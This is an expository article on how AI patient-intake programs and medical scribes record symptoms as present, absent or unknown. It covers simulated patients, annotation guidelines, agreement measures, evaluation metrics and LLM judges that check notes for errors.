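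Models may be too ready to record a definite answer. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a study of 16 interviews with simulated psychiatric patients, found that clinicians marked half of the evaluation fields as unclear or not addressed, and that a language model used those labels much less often. The paper's interpretation is that clinicians declined to judge what nobody had clearly established, while the model tended to commit to an answer. Clinicians also got information without asking questions, whereas every message from the model contained one. When one clinician commented on how hard it was for the patient to escape the numbness, the patient revealed more than they had in answer to the previous question.

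Before it stops asking questions, a program can check whether any unknown item would change its advice. As with the risk scores described earlier, it calculates the result with the item present and again with it absent. If a patient with chest pain cannot say whether one leg is swollen, and the two results are "see a doctor this week" and "go to hospital now", the program should not choose the milder advice just because the item is blank. It can ask the patient to compare both legs, or pass the case to a clinician.

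### Diagnoses with key questions unasked

Language models diagnose less accurately when they have to collect the information themselves. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases, first with the whole case provided, then with only the patient's basic details and main complaint and up to ten turns to request the history, examinations and tests. The share of fully correct diagnoses was on average 12.75 percentage points lower when the models had to request information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with the whole case, fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

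Zhan and colleagues link the fall to inefficient questions and to models settling on a diagnosis too soon. Many cases went from fully correct to wrong without passing through "partly correct", so the models did not become more cautious when they had less information.

Each model also had to give three pieces of evidence from the interview for its diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fully adequate evidence in 42.5% of cases. It diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, so in at least 6.9% it reached the correct diagnosis without fully adequate evidence. A doctor who received such a history would see a plausible diagnosis but could not check it against the patient's answers.

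The models in this test are at least one generation old, and current ones are much stronger. The test also let a model request a whole section of the history at once, so it measures whether a model requests the right kind of information more than whether it would ask about a particular symptom.

An interview published by Saley and colleagues shows a gap of that second kind. The simulated patient was short of breath, had bronchiectasis, a long-term lung disease, and had lost part of a lung to surgery. A small Qwen model asked 13 questions, including some about travel, immobility and blood clots in the family, and favoured a clot in the lung. It never asked about earlier lung disease or surgery. When guided by a network of disease probabilities, the model asked about both and found the right diagnosis.

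### What a simulated patient says off-script

Most of these tests use simulated patients because they are cheap and repeatable, and because the researchers know the correct diagnosis. The simulator is usually a second language model that answers from a written case. No case covers everything a doctor might ask, so the researchers have to decide how the simulator should respond when the case doesn't contain the answer.

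Many simulators answer "no" when the case lacks the information. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the software that prepared the cases had to write "None" wherever the source lacked information, which clearly marks an unknown. But when a model asked about a missing symptom, the simulator could reply "The patient denies this symptom", which turned the unknown into a denial. When a model asked about a missing test, the simulator kept the result unknown by replying that nobody had done the test yet.

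When a case lacks the information a program asks for, some simulators let the patient either express uncertainty or answer no. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) allows an uncertain, unavailable or negative reply. In *DIPSY* (2026), which simulates psychiatric interviews, the patient either expresses uncertainty or says they have not had the symptom. Two programs that asked the same question could therefore record different statuses for the same missing information.

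Others infer the answer from the diagnosis. In *DDO* (2025), if the case does not mention a symptom, the simulator says it is likely present when it is strongly associated with the patient's disease, and likely absent when it is uncommon. This gives away the diagnosis, because a program can ask about the typical symptoms of each disease on its list and pick the disease that gets the most yeses. The program would do worse in a clinic, where patients often lack typical symptoms.

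A third group keeps the item unknown. The instructions in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) include the line "UNKNOWN IS NOT NEGATIVE", and the simulator answers "I don't know" to anything the case does not support. If it can answer only part of a question, it answers that part and lists the rest as unknown. It also gives the same factual answer when a question is rephrased, so a model gains nothing by using plainer words, although a real patient may understand them better.

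A simulated patient who answers "I don't know" when asked whether their chest hurts right now is not believable, and a model might waste turns pursuing the answer. *TeleMedBench* (2026) normally keeps missing information unknown, but it lets the simulator invent a minor detail that fits the case if the patient could plausibly perceive it and "I don't know" would be clearly implausible. The simulator may not invent test results or past care.

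If a simulated patient invents a detail, that detail has to stay the same from one interview to the next. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, a simulated patient whose profile did not mention past therapy reported having had psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. It is fairer for clinicians to list the questions a doctor would probably ask and fill in the answers before any model is tested.

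A simulator may not follow the rule even when its instructions state it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested language models on 960 non-medical problems that stated whether to treat missing information as false, as unknown, or as false only within part of the data. Some models answered "unknown" even when the instructions said to treat missing information as false.

Checks on simulators can miss these mistakes. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three people checked all 265 simulator replies from 45 conversations against the patients' profiles and found that two (0.75%) contradicted them, but a made-up answer about something the profile omits would not count as a contradiction. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The two groups' answers to individual questions differed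 in ways that the distribution of total scores did not show. A simulated patient can therefore seem realistic overall and still have the wrong pattern of present and absent symptoms.

### What a default "no" does to the score

A false "no" can steer the rest of the interview. In an example from Saley and colleagues, the system's network assigns a 76.5% probability to tuberculosis causing fever. If the answer to a question about fever is "no", the program multiplies the weight of tuberculosis by about 0.235. A disease with no link to fever keeps nearly all its weight, so the odds of tuberculosis against that disease fall by a factor of about four. If the patient does have tuberculosis and the "no" came only from a gap in the case notes, the program now gives the right diagnosis less weight, even though the question was sensible.

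Treating missing information as a denial can also raise a model's score. Zhan and colleagues accept evidence, which can include negative findings, only if it appeared in the conversation. A model that cites "the patient denies fever" would pass that check even if the denial was based on missing information.

Saley and colleagues ran their tests with two simulators. The standard one answers "no" to anything the case omits. The "noisy" one randomly gives a plausible answer that fits the diagnosis, replies that the information is unavailable, or expresses uncertainty. The table shows how often each model, without the probability network, ranked the correct diagnosis first.

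| Model | Invented patients, default "no" | Invented patients, noisy | Hospital notes, default "no" | Hospital notes, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 21% | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 34% | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 44% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 122B | 66% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 62% | 63% | 62% |

On the 882 invented patients, every model scored 3 to 9 points lower with the noisy simulator. On 197 cases from real hospital notes about chest conditions, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4. A likely explanation is that an invented profile lists every symptom its patient has, so "no" to anything else is correct. Such a profile is a closed world in Reiter's sense. Hospital notes leave things out, so some of the default denials are false, and replacing them lowers the models' scores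 little, if at all.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the default "no", because the noisy simulator also guesses answers that fit the diagnosis. Those hints may explain an odd result in a third set of cases, where Qwen3 8B had only four abdominal conditions to choose from and scored 52% with the default "no" but 64% with the noisy simulator. Running each case twice, changing only the off-script reply from "no" to "I don't know", would measure the effect directly.

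The choice of simulator can change which system scores higher. On the abdominal cases, the probability network raised Qwen3 8B's score from 52% to 57% when the simulator answered "no" by default, but lowered it from 64% to 58% with the noisy simulator. The network adjusts its probabilities after every denial, so it may gain more than a plain language model from a patient who always gives a definite answer. A model trained with such a patient also gets no practice with "I don't know" answers.

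### Fixed questions or free conversation

A program with a fixed questionnaire asks every patient about every item. A family history printed by one of Slack's programs names four illnesses in relatives, then lists 19 conditions for which the history is negative. A reader can look up the question behind each of the 19, which is rarely possible when a doctor writes "family history negative". Asking everyone the same questions also makes it easy to compare patients.

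The drawbacks are length and rigidity. About half of the hospital staff who took Slack's health interview said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked. Slack also points out that a paper questionnaire cannot explain a question or let the patient qualify an answer. Branching solves part of the problem. A later version for patients at home asked everyone 232 questions and held more than 6,000 further questions, explanations and suggestions, which appeared depending on the answers. But branching also leaves some questions unasked, such as the one about life not being worth living.

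Free conversation lets patients describe problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, and it can work well in practice. Google's AMIE, a conversational system for medical interviews, used text chat to question patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, even though it had no access to medical records. But a model can produce a good list of diagnoses from an incomplete history. For example, it could name the right infection without asking whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

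A program can combine the two by letting the model converse freely while ordinary software keeps a short list of items the patient must be asked about: allergies, current medicines, pregnancy where relevant, and the warning signs for the complaint, such as how suddenly a chest pain began. The software would not let the model finish until each item had an answer or a reason for having none. In the invented chest-pain consultation, this would have added perhaps four questions, and the program could have asked about fever and leg swelling separately.

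## How to write annotation guidelines for patient statuses

A program that must get an answer for every item on a list needs a definition of what counts as an answer. Developers of these programs and of AI scribes put such definitions in annotation guidelines, which tell annotators how to find each symptom or condition in a consultation transcript and choose its status from a fixed set of labels. Developers then train models to reproduce the labels, or score a system by how often it matches them.

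The label set limits what a model can learn. If annotators can choose only "yes" or "no", they must pick one even for a symptom that nobody asked about, and a model trained on their labels learns to do the same. A test based on those labels would also count a correct "unknown" as an error. Developers can merge detailed labels later, but to split a label they have to read the transcripts again.

Developers sometimes remove the "unknown" label. In one collection of emergency department notes, reviewers labelled each patient as having a gout flare, not having one, or unknown. Wu and colleagues turned this into a yes/no task for testing because the unknown notes typically contained no useful clinical information and the label might confuse models. When annotators had marked a condition as undecided or unknown, *A Lightweight API-Based Approach for Building Flexible Clinical NLP Systems* counted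 it as not being in the document. These choices simplify a test, but a system then gets no credit for recognising that a note leaves the question open.

### Three label sets for conversations

Du, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations*, had 18 professional medical scribes label transcripts of 2,950 primary care visits. The scribes picked symptoms from a list of 186 and marked each as "experienced", "not experienced" or "other". They labelled what the patient meant as well as the words. In one example, a patient asked whether their vision is all right replies, "Yeah, but the right one hurts." Eye pain is labelled as experienced and vision loss as not experienced.

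"Other" covers symptoms whose status is unclear from the conversation and symptoms that do not belong in the note. Fever gets this label both when a patient cannot say whether they have had one and when they mention a neighbour's fever. Only the first case needs a follow-up question, but a model trained on these labels cannot learn the difference. Chen and colleagues describe the third label as "unknown", which is narrower than how the scribes used it.

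*A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* describes IMCS-21, a collection of 4,116 online consultations in Chinese about children's illnesses. Medical students labelled each symptom as positive, negative or not sure, depending on whether the child had it. Under the instructions for the version that Wu and colleagues use, the status depends on the entire dialogue, not only the current sentence. This matters when patients correct themselves, as in the chest-pain consultation, where the remark about the stairs came minutes after the first "no".

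The label "not sure" covers both unknown and possible conditions. *PromptCBLUE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from this collection in which a doctor recommends a chest X-ray to rule out pneumonia, and pneumonia is labelled as not settled by the context. A condition the doctor wants to test for therefore gets the same label as one the parent could not answer a question about. The doctor also mentions controlling infection, depending on the results, and the child is labelled as having an infection. The annotators seem to have taken a treatment plan as evidence of the illness.

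The Chinese task CHIP-MDCFNPC has four labels: positive, negative, other and not labelled. "Other" applies when the patient did not answer, did not know or answered unclearly. "Not labelled" covers general medical remarks and disease names within drug or test names. Unlike Du and colleagues' scheme, this one separates unknown items from irrelevant ones. But "positive" includes illnesses that the patient might develop. In Wu and colleagues' example, a doctor warns that lack of treatment will probably lead to disease A, and disease A is labelled positive.

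Labelling each mention separately can also produce contradictory entries for the same illness. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a doctor asks about an underactive thyroid, using two Chinese names for it, and the patient replies that they are in Malaysia and cannot understand the test report. One name is labelled "other" and the second "not labelled", probably because the doctor later uses the second name in a general remark about who needs thyroid hormone.

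The table applies the three sets of definitions to invented remarks about fever.

| What happens in the consultation | Du and colleagues | IMCS-21 | CHIP-MDCFNPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about fever, the patient says "no" | Not experienced | Negative | Negative |
| Asked about fever, the patient says "I'm not sure" | Other | Not sure | Other |
| The patient says "My sister has a fever" | Other | Not sure | Not labelled |
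| The doctor says "Without treatment you will probably get a fever" | Other | Not sure | Positive |
| Nobody mentions fever | No label | No label | No label |

The published definitions do not settle every case, so some entries, such as the sister's fever under IMCS-21, are the most likely reading.

None of the three schemes records who supplied the information. MIE, a collection of 1,120 Chinese heart consultations described in *Automatically Extracting Information in Medical Dialogue* (2022), does so with five labels that combine source and status: patient-positive, patient-negative, doctor-positive, doctor-negative and unknown. This separates a patient's denial from a doctor's finding of absence.

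### Giving silence a label

Annotators in all of these conversation schemes label only what somebody mentions. A 2008 competition on obesity and related illnesses, run by the same i2b2 project as the 2010 challenge, used a fixed list of diseases instead. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* describes the data, 1,237 hospital discharge summaries in which experts marked every disease on the list as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned, so even a summary that did not mention asthma got a label for it.

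A label also needs examples in the training data. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* reports that the competition's training data had very few diseases marked absent or questionable, and none for depression. A model trained on these discharge summaries could learn to recognize when nobody mentions depression, but not when a doctor rules it out. Doctors have little reason to use a discharge summary to list diseases the patient doesn't have. Conversations should contain more explicit negatives, because patients answer questions, but a team still has to check that each label occurs often enough for every important item.

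### Measuring agreement

If two trained annotators often choose different labels for the same conversation, a model cannot be expected to match either of them. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because two people who mark nearly everything "absent" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

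Suppose two annotators label 100 items, and each marks 80 absent and 20 present. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If each had marked 50 absent and 50 present, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Annotators can agree poorly on a rare label without lowering the overall percentage agreement much. If two annotators each mark five of 100 items as unknown and have only one of those items in common, they agree on whether an item is unknown for 92 of the 100, but kappa for that label is only 0.16. A team that cares about unknowns should therefore calculate kappa for each status separately.

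Du and colleagues had three scribes label each of 1,000 conversations, and agreement on half of these was low (kappa 0.4). They give three reasons. Patients and doctors talk about symptoms in vague, informal ways. Scribes disagreed about which words to mark. They also often disagreed about which of several closely related labels to choose. When a patient said that exercises had hurt "a lot", for example, both "musculoskeletal pain" and general pain were valid labels.

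For symptom labels in IMCS-21, kappa was 0.93. This is not comparable with the figure from Du and colleagues, whose scribes had to find the words and pick one of 186 symptoms as well as a status. The IMCS-21 figure appears to cover only the status of symptoms that the annotators had already found. Kappa for finding medical terms in IMCS-21 was 0.83.

Other results from Du and colleagues suggest that status was easier for people to label than the symptom itself. They compared each scribe's labels with the combined vote of all three. The average F1 score was 0.84 for the symptom alone and 0.78 for symptom and status together, so a scribe who had the symptom right also had the status right about 93% of the time (0.78/0.84). The same calculation gives about 82% for their best model. The scribes' scores are somewhat too high because each scribe's own labels counted towards the vote.

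Annotators also need to know what each item includes. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, five doctors searched patient reports for a list of illnesses without being given definitions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for diabetes but 0.51 for "kidney disease", because some doctors did not count kidney stones. A guideline for chest pain should state that a racing heart counts as palpitations, and whether pressure in the chest counts as pain.

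### A proposed guideline

The following guideline combines features of the published schemes with the distinctions between kinds of unknown, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Annotators fill in six fields for each item.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Item | A symptom, condition or allergy, from the checklist or raised in the conversation |
| Status | Present, absent, possible or unknown |
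| Source | The patient, a companion, the clinician's examination, or a test or earlier record |
| Time | The period the status refers to, such as "now" or "last week" |
| Reason, if unknown | Not asked, no clear answer, or patient does not know |
| Supporting words | The exact question and reply, or the statement, behind the entry |

A denial does not need its own label, because "absent" with the patient as the source already means that the patient said no.

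The annotators follow nine rules:

1. Label every item on the checklist for the patient's complaint, then add anything else that came up. If nobody raised a checklist item, enter "unknown, not asked".
2. Enter "absent" only with a quotation that supports it. Without one, the item is unknown.
3. Treat a plain "no" to a list joined by "or" as a "no" to each item, and quote the whole question. If the reply names only some of the items, the others are unknown. If "and" joins the list, a "no" leaves every item unknown.
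4. When a patient corrects an earlier answer, use the later one and quote both. When two answers refer to different times, make two entries. When they conflict and nothing settles the matter, enter "unknown, no clear answer".
5. Put a relative's illness under family history. It does not change the patient's own status for that illness.
6. Date past conditions. "I had asthma as a child" makes asthma present in childhood and leaves current asthma unknown.
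7. Treat "not really" and "sort of" as "no clear answer" unless the patient's next words settle the matter.
8. If a reply is inaudible in the transcript, listen to the recording. If it is still unclear, or the patient may have nodded, enter "no clear answer" unless somebody put the reply into words, as in "You're shaking your head, so no pain today".
9. Use "possible" only when somebody judged that the patient may have the condition. Do not label general medical remarks or warnings about the future.

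Some of these rules could reasonably go the other way. A stricter third rule would mark every item in a list unknown after a plain "no", because patients may answer only for the last symptom they heard. That would discard many accurate denials, and the full quotation already lets a cautious reader ask again. The seventh rule will produce some unnecessary unknowns, because "not really" often means no. But patients who answer vaguely may also have the symptom. A patient in one of Du and colleagues' examples answered "Well sort of" to a question about eye problems and turned out to have a painful eye.

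Annotators also need a way to record their own doubts, or they will use "unknown" for transcripts they find hard to follow. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled falls, infections and other harmful events in Scottish hospital records, and could mark any label they were unsure of as "low confidence". They used a separate mark, "suspected", when the doctor was unsure of a diagnosis.

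Clinicians should choose the checklist. *MediTOD* (2024), a collection of English history-taking conversations, gives its annotators a rule of thumb that can help: the labels should let a doctor make a diagnosis without reading the conversation. The labels should also be enough for a doctor to prescribe safely, because a chest pain checklist designed only for diagnosis could leave out drug allergies.

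### The chest-pain consultation under two schemes

The table shows the invented consultation from the first section, labelled with the proposed guideline. In the last column, the same annotator can choose only "yes" or "no". The chest pain is labelled present under both schemes.

| Item | Status | Source and time | Reason, if unknown | Supporting words | Yes/no scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | Absent | Patient, now | | The doctor's question, then "no" | No |
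| Fever | Unknown | | No clear answer | "Any fever, cough or leg swelling?", then "No, no cough" | No |
| Cough | Absent | Patient, now | | The same question and reply | No |
| Leg swelling | Unknown | | No clear answer | The same question and reply | No |
| Sweating | Unknown | | Not asked | None | No |
| Drug allergies | Unknown | | No clear answer | The doctor's question; the reply is inaudible | No |
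| Heart disease in the family | Unknown | | Patient does not know | "I was adopted" | No |
| Palpitations | Present | Patient, on the stairs | | "No", then "my heart did race on the stairs" | Yes |

The yes/no column contains seven negatives, but the patient's answers support only two of them. The annotator made no careless mistakes and even caught the correction about palpitations. The other five entries are "no" because the scheme allowed only "yes" or "no".

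A careless system also scores higher than an accurate one against the yes/no labels. The careless note from the first section matches them on seven of the eight items, all except palpitations. A system that recorded every status correctly would match on only three, because its five unknowns would count as errors.

Leaving the five items blank would avoid the false negatives, but it would also omit the reason for each gap, which the next doctor could use to work out how to fill it.

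### Whether more labels lower agreement

This guideline's six fields take longer to fill in than one, and they give annotators more chances to disagree. *The Medical Scribe* (2020) reports this problem from an earlier attempt to label medical conversations. The team first asked its labellers to mark all the relevant clinical information at once, using one large set of labels. The work was slow and mentally demanding, and the results were inconsistent. The team then split the task into several passes through each conversation, each covering only a few kinds of information.

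Guellil and colleagues measured how much agreement between annotators fell as the labels became finer. A junior doctor and a geriatrician labelled the same discharge summaries, first 50 in a pilot and later 409 for the final test set. The researchers calculated kappa for which events each summary mentioned, then with negation included, and then with every detail, such as whether the event was suspected, was in the past, or began in hospital.

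| Labels compared | Kappa, pilot | Kappa, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Event only | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| Event and negation | 0.905 | 0.923 |
| Event and all details | 0.714 | 0.826 |

Adding negation barely lowered kappa, while adding the full set of details lowered it by about 0.1 in the test set. Between the two rounds, the annotators discussed their disagreements and added examples to the guideline, and agreement improved far more on the detailed labels than on the simple ones. Some of the improvement could come from differences between the two sets of summaries. The summaries were also written notes, not conversations.

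Annotators may agree less on conversations than on notes. *Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data* (2020) applied one scheme to both, and kappa for finding medical terms was 0.91 on notes and 0.86 on conversations. This is weak evidence, because the two experts labelled only one document of each type for the comparison.

Practice rounds help annotators apply a guideline consistently. For *Development of a Corpus Annotated With Mentions of Pain*, annotators worked through four training rounds of about 200 mental health records each, and the team discussed disagreements and improved the guideline after every round. Agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.77 to 0.88.

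Guidelines probably need the most examples for deciding whether a patient has answered a question at all. For *RoBuster*, annotators judged the quality of physiotherapy trials by answering set questions about each published report. In about 83% of their disagreements over answers, one annotator had answered the question and the other had chosen "No Information". Trial reports are very different from consultations, but annotators of consultations face the same decision whenever a patient's reply is vague. Guidelines should therefore include many borderline replies, each with its correct label.

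Lower agreement on detailed labels does not make the simpler ones less reliable. Guellil and colleagues calculated all three rows of the table from the same annotations by ignoring some of the details. A team using the proposed guideline could likewise merge the three reasons for "unknown" and keep the four statuses if annotators cannot distinguish the reasons reliably.

Dividing the work into two passes would also save effort. Annotators could find the items and the supporting words in the first pass, then assign statuses, sources and times in the second. Software could then search for checklist items that nobody mentioned and suggest "not asked". The IMCS-21 team similarly used a simple program to suggest labels for medical terms before the annotators started. However, annotators might accept suggestions without checking them. A program that searched only for "palpitations" would wrongly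 suggest "not asked" for a patient who mentions a racing heart, and a hurried annotator might not correct it.

### Settling disagreements

For IMCS-21, two annotators labelled each consultation and a third resolved their disagreements. Du and colleagues combined the labels of three scribes by voting. Voting works well when one scribe overlooks a symptom that the other two marked, but badly when two scribes choose different valid names for a symptom and the third misses it, because no label then has a majority.

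Du and colleagues therefore also tried giving a model credit for matching any of the three scribes, and their best model's F1 score for symptom and status rose from 0.58 to 0.69. This rule is fair when two names for a pain are equally good, but it is a poor rule for statuses. If two scribes mark fever as unknown and the third assumes it is absent, a model that records "no fever" without evidence gets full credit.

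Checking the supporting words is a better way to settle disagreements about a status than voting, because two annotators can make the same assumption and outvote the one who noticed that nobody asked. If annotators disagree about whether fever is absent, the one who chose "absent" has to quote the question and reply. If there was no such exchange, the status is unknown. A third annotator, preferably a clinician, decides only the cases where both annotators quote the same words, such as "not really", but read them differently.

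Labelling everything twice is expensive, and few teams do it. Guellil and colleagues had both annotators label 459 of their 2,040 summaries, and the junior doctor labelled the rest alone. This is sensible if the double-labelled part includes all the conversations used for testing, since an error in a test label affects every system's score. Whenever a disagreement leads to a new rule, the team should also recheck its earlier labels, or the same reply will have different labels depending on when it was labelled.

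## How to test whether a system keeps the statuses apart

Once annotators have labelled a set of consultations, a developer can run a system on them and count the entries that differ from the annotators' labels. A system that records every unknown item as absent can still get a perfect score on some measures.

### A hundred items

Suppose annotators have labelled 100 items, of which 30 are present, 50 absent and 20 unknown. A system gets every present and absent item right but records all 20 unknown items as absent.

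| Correct status | Recorded as present | Recorded as absent | Recorded as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (30) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent (50) | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Unknown (20) | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Common measures give very different impressions of this system.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present-or-not accuracy | Merge absent and unknown into "not present", then take the share of items that are right | 100/100 = 100% |
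| Three-way accuracy | Share of items with the right status | 80/100 = 80% |
| Precision on "absent" | Share of the items recorded as absent that are absent | 50/70 = 71% |
| Recall on "unknown" | Share of the unknown items recorded as unknown | 0/20 = 0 |
| Macro F1 | Plain average of the F1 scores for the three statuses | (1 + 0.83 + 0)/3 = 0.61 |

Present-or-not accuracy cannot detect the fault because it groups "absent" with "unknown", the two statuses the system confuses. Three-way accuracy falls to 80% but does not show which status is wrong. Precision on "absent" matters most to a prescriber. Here, 20 of the 70 recorded negatives were never established. Recall on "unknown" shows that the system is misclassifying the unknown items. Macro F1 is low because it gives the 20 unknown items as much weight as the 50 absent ones.

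Some of these results depend on the mix of items. With 65 absent and only 5 unknown items, the same faulty system would have 95% three-way accuracy and 93% precision for "absent", but its recall for "unknown" would still be zero. A test that includes only symptoms somebody mentioned will have few unknown items, so it will make the fault look minor. Developers should therefore report recall for each status and publish the full table of counts.

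### Weighting errors by harm

Suppose a second system records all 50 absent items as unknown and gets everything else right. It makes 50 errors, compared with the first system's 20, and its macro F1 is only 0.48. But its errors lead to repeated questions and some needless tests, while the first system's errors could lead to a missed diagnosis or an unsafe prescription.

Weights can take this into account. The tester gives each type of error a weight, adds up the weights of all the errors, and divides by the number of items:

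average harm = (sum of the weights of all errors) / (number of items)

If a needless unknown has a weight of 1 and an invented negative has a weight of *w*, the second system scores 50/100 and the first scores 20*w*/100, so the first is worse whenever *w* is above 2.5. Most clinicians would presumably choose a weight far above 2.5 for a penicillin allergy and perhaps one below 2.5 for itchy skin. One set of weights for every item is therefore too crude, and a test should at least separate allergies and warning signs from everything else.

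Before anyone sees the results, the people who act on the records should set the weights together with patients, who are harmed by missed illnesses and burdened by repeated questions. A vendor that set the weights afterwards could pick values that favour its own product.

People and models need written definitions to weigh errors consistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same 171 details without definitions and barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details, though some of the gain may come from using different models and details. Under the rubric, an error is critical if the next clinician might act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. Examples are recording a wrong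 allergy and leaving out a pertinent negative that justifies the treatment. The two doctors who graded errors in the study of three commercial scribes used the same rubric.

Another approach weights each fact by its value for diagnosis. *MED-OMIT*, the method in *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), uses the number of possible diagnoses a fact supports or refutes. This suits pertinent negatives, but a drug allergy usually supports no diagnosis and would get almost no weight.

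### Scores that count matching words

Many evaluations compare a machine-written note with a person's by counting the words they share. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical text, uses BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore alongside a language model's ratings. BLEU counts the single words and word pairs that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

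Suppose the person wrote "The patient has no history of penicillin allergy". A system that writes "The patient has a history of penicillin allergy" matches seven of the eight words in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.88 out of 1. A system that correctly writes "Not allergic to penicillin" matches only one word and scores 0.17. BERTScore should treat "allergic" and "allergy" as similar and rate the correct line higher, but the dangerous line still differs from the original by only one word. In a 400-word note, dropping "no" affects 0.25% of the words.

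Standard measures also miss tentative diagnoses that have no support. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added such diagnoses to patients' records. Language models carried them into later summaries, and the usual scores did not reflect this. The added text was artificial and the hospital records predate AI-written notes, so the problem may be larger or smaller in current records.

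Checking one statement at a time avoids the weakness of word counts. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes software that splits a summary into statements and compares each with the patient's record. A separate negation check catches a summary that reads "antibiotics were not prescribed" when the record describes three days of intravenous antibiotics. That check only works when the record contradicts the summary, so it would miss an invented "no sweating" if the record doesn't mention sweating. A checker for consultation notes would also have to reject every negative that has no supporting statement.

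### Errors in the reference notes

A comparison with a clinician's note is also reliable only if the note is right. Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. PriMock57 contains consultations between UK doctors and actors, and ACI-Bench contains simulated US visits. All 98 usable notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or treats the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

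The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones. More than half (574) were missing facts, and 154 were statements the transcript didn't support. Another 107 turned a tentative remark into a definite one, in effect recording a possible condition as present. In one case, a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" became a firm diagnosis.

The 100% figure depends on a single model applying a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so they leave out more facts. A good note can leave out much of a conversation, but a system that faithfully records what the patient said will still lose points when it differs from a reference note that does not record it faithfully.

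Scoring a system against notes from real visits rewards invented negatives more directly, because those notes can list negatives that nobody stated during the visit. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts from 3,000 US primary care visits with reference notes based on the patients' records, and used a language model to assign a cause to each fact missing from a draft. One category, covering 11.2% of the missing facts, includes both "defaulted negatives" of this kind and vague references such as "same as last time", so the share of negatives alone is unknown.

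Some of those negatives may be true, since a doctor can see that a patient is not sweating, but a scribe has only the recording. Under this kind of scoring, a scribe loses a point if it leaves out "no sweating" because nobody mentioned it, and gains one if it guesses.

The reference standard (the answers against which a tester scores a system) should therefore come from the transcript. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. On 27 consultations they had written themselves, it found 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. It also found 13 facts the writers had overlooked in the 30 consultations they wrote, mostly safety advice and pertinent negatives. A list of established facts leaves out questions nobody asked, so a test of statuses also needs the checklist described in the section on annotation guidelines.

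### Can a second model check the notes?

Comparing hundreds of notes with their transcripts takes clinicians a long time, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, read both and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well judges find a single planted error.

They corrected the clinicians' notes, then made 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in 202 they added or altered something. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models.

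The researchers built eight versions of a simple judge. Some looked only for unsupported statements, and others also looked for missing ones. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Each version used either a single attempt or the combination of eight. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

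The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A hospital doesn't have a correct version of each note for comparison, so the researchers also measured how often each judge flagged single notes. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the notes without any. The best of the versions that gave scores caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others.

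Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that an added statement gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, while an omission gives it none. Changing the wording, adding votes and using software to improve the instructions did not produce a usable judge.

Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better. The researchers tested two ways of doing this on 293 notes with omissions and 112 without.

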